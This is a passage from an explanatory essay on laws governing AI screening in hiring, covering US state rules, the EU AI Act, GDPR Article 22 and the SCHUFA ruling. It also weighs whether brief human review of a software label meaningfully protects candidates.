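Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in employment decisions if the use has a discriminatory effect. It also requires employers to tell people about the AI. The Act has no exception for software whose output a person reviews. Connecticut's law, effective 1 October 2026, states explicitly that using such software is no defence to a discrimination claim. Colorado's new law contains a similar provision.

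### How a 20-second review can change the rules

Suppose the employer with the payroll vacancy is large enough to be covered by California's privacy rules and has the same vacancy in each place. The software labels the bookkeeper "low". The recruiter, who knows what the label means and has the authority to ignore it, looks at her CV for 20 seconds and rejects her. At that pace, reviewing all 140 applications takes about 47 minutes.

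| Rule | When it applies | Effect of the 20-second review |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The label outweighs every other criterion, or overrules other conclusions | The employer can say the CV counted just as much, and skip the audit and notice |
| California, privacy rules | Nobody with authority analyses the label and other relevant information | The employer can say the recruiter did so, and skip the notice |
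| California, civil rights rules | The software makes the decision or helps a person make it | None |
| Colorado | The label affected the outcome, which the state presumes if the recruiter saw it | None, unless the employer proves a real independent review |
| Illinois | The use of AI has a discriminatory effect | None |

If the recruiter follows nearly every label, pass-through is close to 1, and the software has almost the same effect as if it rejected people by itself. Although the review changes the employer's paperwork, it has little effect on the bookkeeper's chances.

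Twenty seconds probably isn't enough to "analyse" anything, so the employer may be breaking California's rules. But the employer is the first to judge whether the rules apply, and if it decides they don't, the bookkeeper never receives the notice that might have led her to ask how the recruiter used the label. Colorado's presumption handles this better, because an employer that wants to rely on its reviewers has to keep evidence of what they did.

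### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters applications, evaluates candidates or informs promotion decisions as high-risk. It exempts some tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never tools that profile people, which includes using their personal data to predict their performance at work. A profiling tool therefore remains high-risk even if a person reviews its recommendations.

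Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop AI systems for hiring and promotion to design them so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and override it. Article 26 requires employers that use these systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments, which EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026, postpone them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems.

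Article 14 also requires providers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first time an EU law has named a cognitive bias. The drafting history doesn't explain why the Act names only this one. The European Parliament, citing experiments, had warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, but the final Act omits that explanation.

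Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticize the Act for placing the duty on the provider, or at least on the provider alone. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the employer controls the workload, the training and whether managers punish overrides, which also affect how much people defer to software. The Act places the duty there because it follows the model of EU product safety law, which holds the maker responsible for the product.

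A provider might try to comply by displaying a sentence about automation bias, but the experiments on warnings suggest that this would do little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that regulators should read the Act as requiring measures that actually make automation bias less likely. They also warn that a provider worried about the rule could encourage reviewers to distrust the software too much, so that they reject good recommendations as well as bad ones.

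It would be hard to prove that a provider or employer had failed, since a low override rate doesn't by itself show automation bias. A joint audit could show what recruiters would have decided alone, but a regulator would also need to know which decision was better, and people often disagree about who the best candidate was. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and employers accountable.

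### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions affect them significantly. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

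A case about credit scores makes it doubtful that a recruiter's approval exempts an employer from Article 22. A lender in Germany refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that only the lender had made a decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument (case C-634/21) and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency would have owed no explanation for a decision it hadn't officially made.

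The same reasoning could apply to hiring, although the Court set no threshold for "strongly". Suppose recruiters reject 96% of the people the software labels "low" but interview only half of those it labels "strong". They often depart from the software, but a "low" label still practically determines the outcome. A regulator should therefore check how often recruiters follow each label, because an average across all labels could hide the difference.

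SCHUFA produced its scores as an independent business, but a recruitment vendor often processes applicants' data on an employer's behalf. When it does, the employer would probably bear most of the responsibility under Article 22. Either way, the bookkeeper would have a stronger claim to an explanation than someone whose application a recruiter had seriously considered.

### Does mandatory oversight protect candidates?

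Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that laws requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. The promise of oversight also makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed software, and lets agencies and vendors blame the person overseeing it. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the software and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review both.

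Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi defend human oversight in *Better Together*, a 2025 legal article (not the recruitment study of the same title mentioned earlier), while acknowledging that reviewers may defer to the AI, lack time or know too little to challenge it. They give two reasons for involving a person besides catching errors. Software can't be legally liable, so putting someone in charge of it makes it easier to hold people to account. A person can also respond to individual circumstances. Their example is a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns about an undiagnosed disability or problems at home, and offers support instead of just recording the grade.

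They also find the AI Act inadequate by its own standards, because it contains too little about how organisations should arrange oversight and nothing about how long that oversight should last. A recruiter with 140 applications to review and a meeting in ten minutes has little chance to show the understanding the teacher did.

The experiments mostly support Green on whether reviewers can spot bias, but this doesn't mean employers should remove the reviewers. At the Danish job portal, recruiters contacted a more balanced group of people than they would have by following the AI's ranking, even though nobody had asked them to correct the ranking.

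Green's point about blame doesn't fully apply to private employers. In US discrimination cases the employer normally pays, and most federal appeals courts have held that individual managers aren't personally liable under Title VII. The recruiter may lose their job or reputation, but blaming them doesn't get the employer out of the lawsuit. Vendors have more to gain from blaming the reviewer, as Workday has done.

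Under Colorado's law, courts will divide fault between the developer and the employer according to what each did. Contracts that make one of them cover damages for the other's own discrimination will generally be void. A developer isn't liable for uses it neither intended nor advertised, so developers have a reason to write careful instructions about human review and leave employers to follow them.

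A legal requirement for human oversight is easier to defend when it adds to audits and notices than when it replaces them. The AI Act will require oversight alongside other duties for high-risk systems. If oversight replaced audits and notices, the bookkeeper might lose her right to know about the software and get only 20 seconds of a recruiter's attention instead.
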